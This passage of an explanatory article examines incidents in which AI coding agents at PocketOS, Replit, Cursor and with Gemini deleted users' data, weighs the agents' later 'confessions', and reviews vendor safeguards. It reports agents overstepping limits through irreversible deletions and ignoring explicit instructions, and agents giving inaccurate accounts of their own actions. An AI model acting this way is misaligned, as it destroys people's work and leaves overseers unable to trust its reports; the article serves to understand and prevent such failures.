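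Gupta's request was also clear, but the agent was wrong about what was on his computer. A clarifying question wouldn't have helped, because Gupta had no reason to know that the folder was missing. The agent could have checked by listing the folder, which would have taken almost no time.

The PocketOS incident is harder to classify. Ji and colleagues treat it as an underspecified instruction, in which the user meant the agent to stay within staging but the instruction didn't enforce that limit. Crane stresses that nobody asked for a deletion. The task was underspecified in that it didn't tell the agent how to deal with the credentials, but no instruction can anticipate every obstacle. Adding "work only in staging" might not have helped, because if the agent took the volume to be part of staging, as it later wrote, deleting it would have seemed to comply.

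PocketOS had relevant rules. One prohibited guessing, which helps only if the model recognises that it is guessing. Another, as the agent quoted it, banned destructive "git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Git is a system for tracking changes to code, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so the rule's literal wording didn't cover what the agent did. A careful colleague would still have applied it to any irreversible deletion. An agent sometimes has to apply a prohibition more widely than its wording, although doing the same with a permission is dangerous.

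Other reports vary in the same way. One headline that Ji and colleagues cite describes a man who asked Claude to "organize" his wife's computer and lost her family photos. That request is closer to being truly ambiguous, since organising files can include deleting some. Crane mentions a Cursor user who asked for help finding duplicate articles and lost a dissertation, although finding duplicates doesn't require deleting anything. He also describes a user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", after which Cursor's agent acknowledged the instruction and ran more commands. A Cursor team member blamed a critical bug in the feature that should have enforced the restriction, so the software around a model can fail too.

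### What an agent's "confession" is worth

In all three cases, the agent produced a message accepting blame. Crane presents his agent's message as an admission "on the record", and it is the main source for what the agent assumed. According to the message, the agent guessed that deleting the volume would affect only staging and didn't verify this.

When a user asks an agent why it deleted something, the model writes a new explanation based on its context, which usually includes the commands it ran, their results, its rules and the user's accusation. It can therefore describe the commands accurately, but it has to infer why it ran them, much as an outsider would, unless the harness kept any reasoning it wrote beforehand. A model that reads a rule against guessing next to a log of an unchecked deletion might well write "I guessed", whatever led to the deletion. The Verge advises caution about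 the PocketOS details for this reason.

Some of these messages also conflict with other evidence. Replit's agent wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", but Lemkin had been building the app for about nine days. It also falsely claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. It attributed the deletion to panic over empty query results, though a log could confirm only that the results were empty.

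According to Gemini's message, it had sent the files to "an unknown location", which doesn't match the explanation that each file overwrote the one before. In a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage, a commenter quotes Gupta as saying that he wrote the technical analysis behind that explanation with AI help and knew almost nothing about the Windows commands involved.

People in the same discussion disagree about whether a model's explanations of its own actions are useful. One argues that a model can read a long log faster than a person can and may spot the command that failed. Another replies that a model given an invented log will produce reasons for actions it never took. Both may be right. An investigator can use an explanation to decide where to look, but still has to check it against the log. Researchers could measure the problem by adding invented actions to some logs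 and comparing how models explain the real and invented ones.

The human accounts have their own weaknesses. When Crane published his post, he had customers to answer to and had already contacted lawyers. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that he also blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Masad had a product to defend. He and Lemkin had opposing interests but agreed that Replit's agent had deleted production data, which makes this one of the best-supported facts in the three cases.

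Even a reliable record of an agent's reasoning wouldn't show how training contributed to it. Claude Opus 4.6 might have deleted the volume because its training rewarded finishing tasks, because it hadn't learned how Railway's volumes work, or because something in its prompt encouraged it to continue. Each incident involves one model in one setting, with no differently trained version for comparison.

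### What vendors changed

Replit made the most extensive documented changes. According to SaaStr, Masad announced within 72 hours that Replit would have separate databases for development and production, better rollback, agent access to Replit's documentation, and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Replit's blog, as relayed by PulseAugur, later announced that the separate databases and the planning mode had launched.

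According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and can only read a copy of it. This protection doesn't depend on how the model interprets a request, so it should prevent a repeat of the July deletion even if the agent ignores an instruction again. The agent can still change the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, and publishing the app applies the change to production. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, but this safeguard depends on people reading what they approve, and they often don't read it carefully.

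The restriction also covers only the production database that Replit manages. Some apps use stored connection details to reach an outside database. If the agent can use those details to change the database, the user could face much the same problem as PocketOS did with its token.

Replit has also made mistakes easier to undo. Users can schedule backups of production data, and must type "restore" before replacing the current data with a backup, according to Replit's recovery guide. If someone removes a production database by mistake, Replit can recover it within seven days. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode is a true code freeze, because it lets users talk to the agent safely but doesn't lock the code against later changes.

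Crane called for similar protections at Railway and other companies that connect agents to live systems. He wanted them to limit tokens to particular operations and environments, store backups away from the original data, publish recovery times, and protect destructive actions with a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. He made these demands before Railway recovered the data, so they don't show what Railway did afterwards. He suggested making the user type the volume's name, but this would be a weak barrier because an agent that can send a deletion request can probably supply a name too. A code sent to the owner's phone would be stronger, as long as the agent has no access to the phone.

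Access tokens with limited permissions would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. Gupta's agent needed permission to move files to do its job, so a backup would have helped there instead. Several people in the discussion on frontpage recommend saving a version of the project in git before each request. One of them adds that an agent can delete git's own records as easily as any other file, so the copy has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. Railway's backups didn't help PocketOS because the agent could reach them.

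Users of Claude Code can also specify which actions need permission, but some programmers prefer to give it more freedom to save time (Fortune, 2026). Ji and colleagues therefore suggest a further barrier in the operating system, which could block commands such as mass deletions or require outside confirmation for them, even if the model and harness had allowed them.
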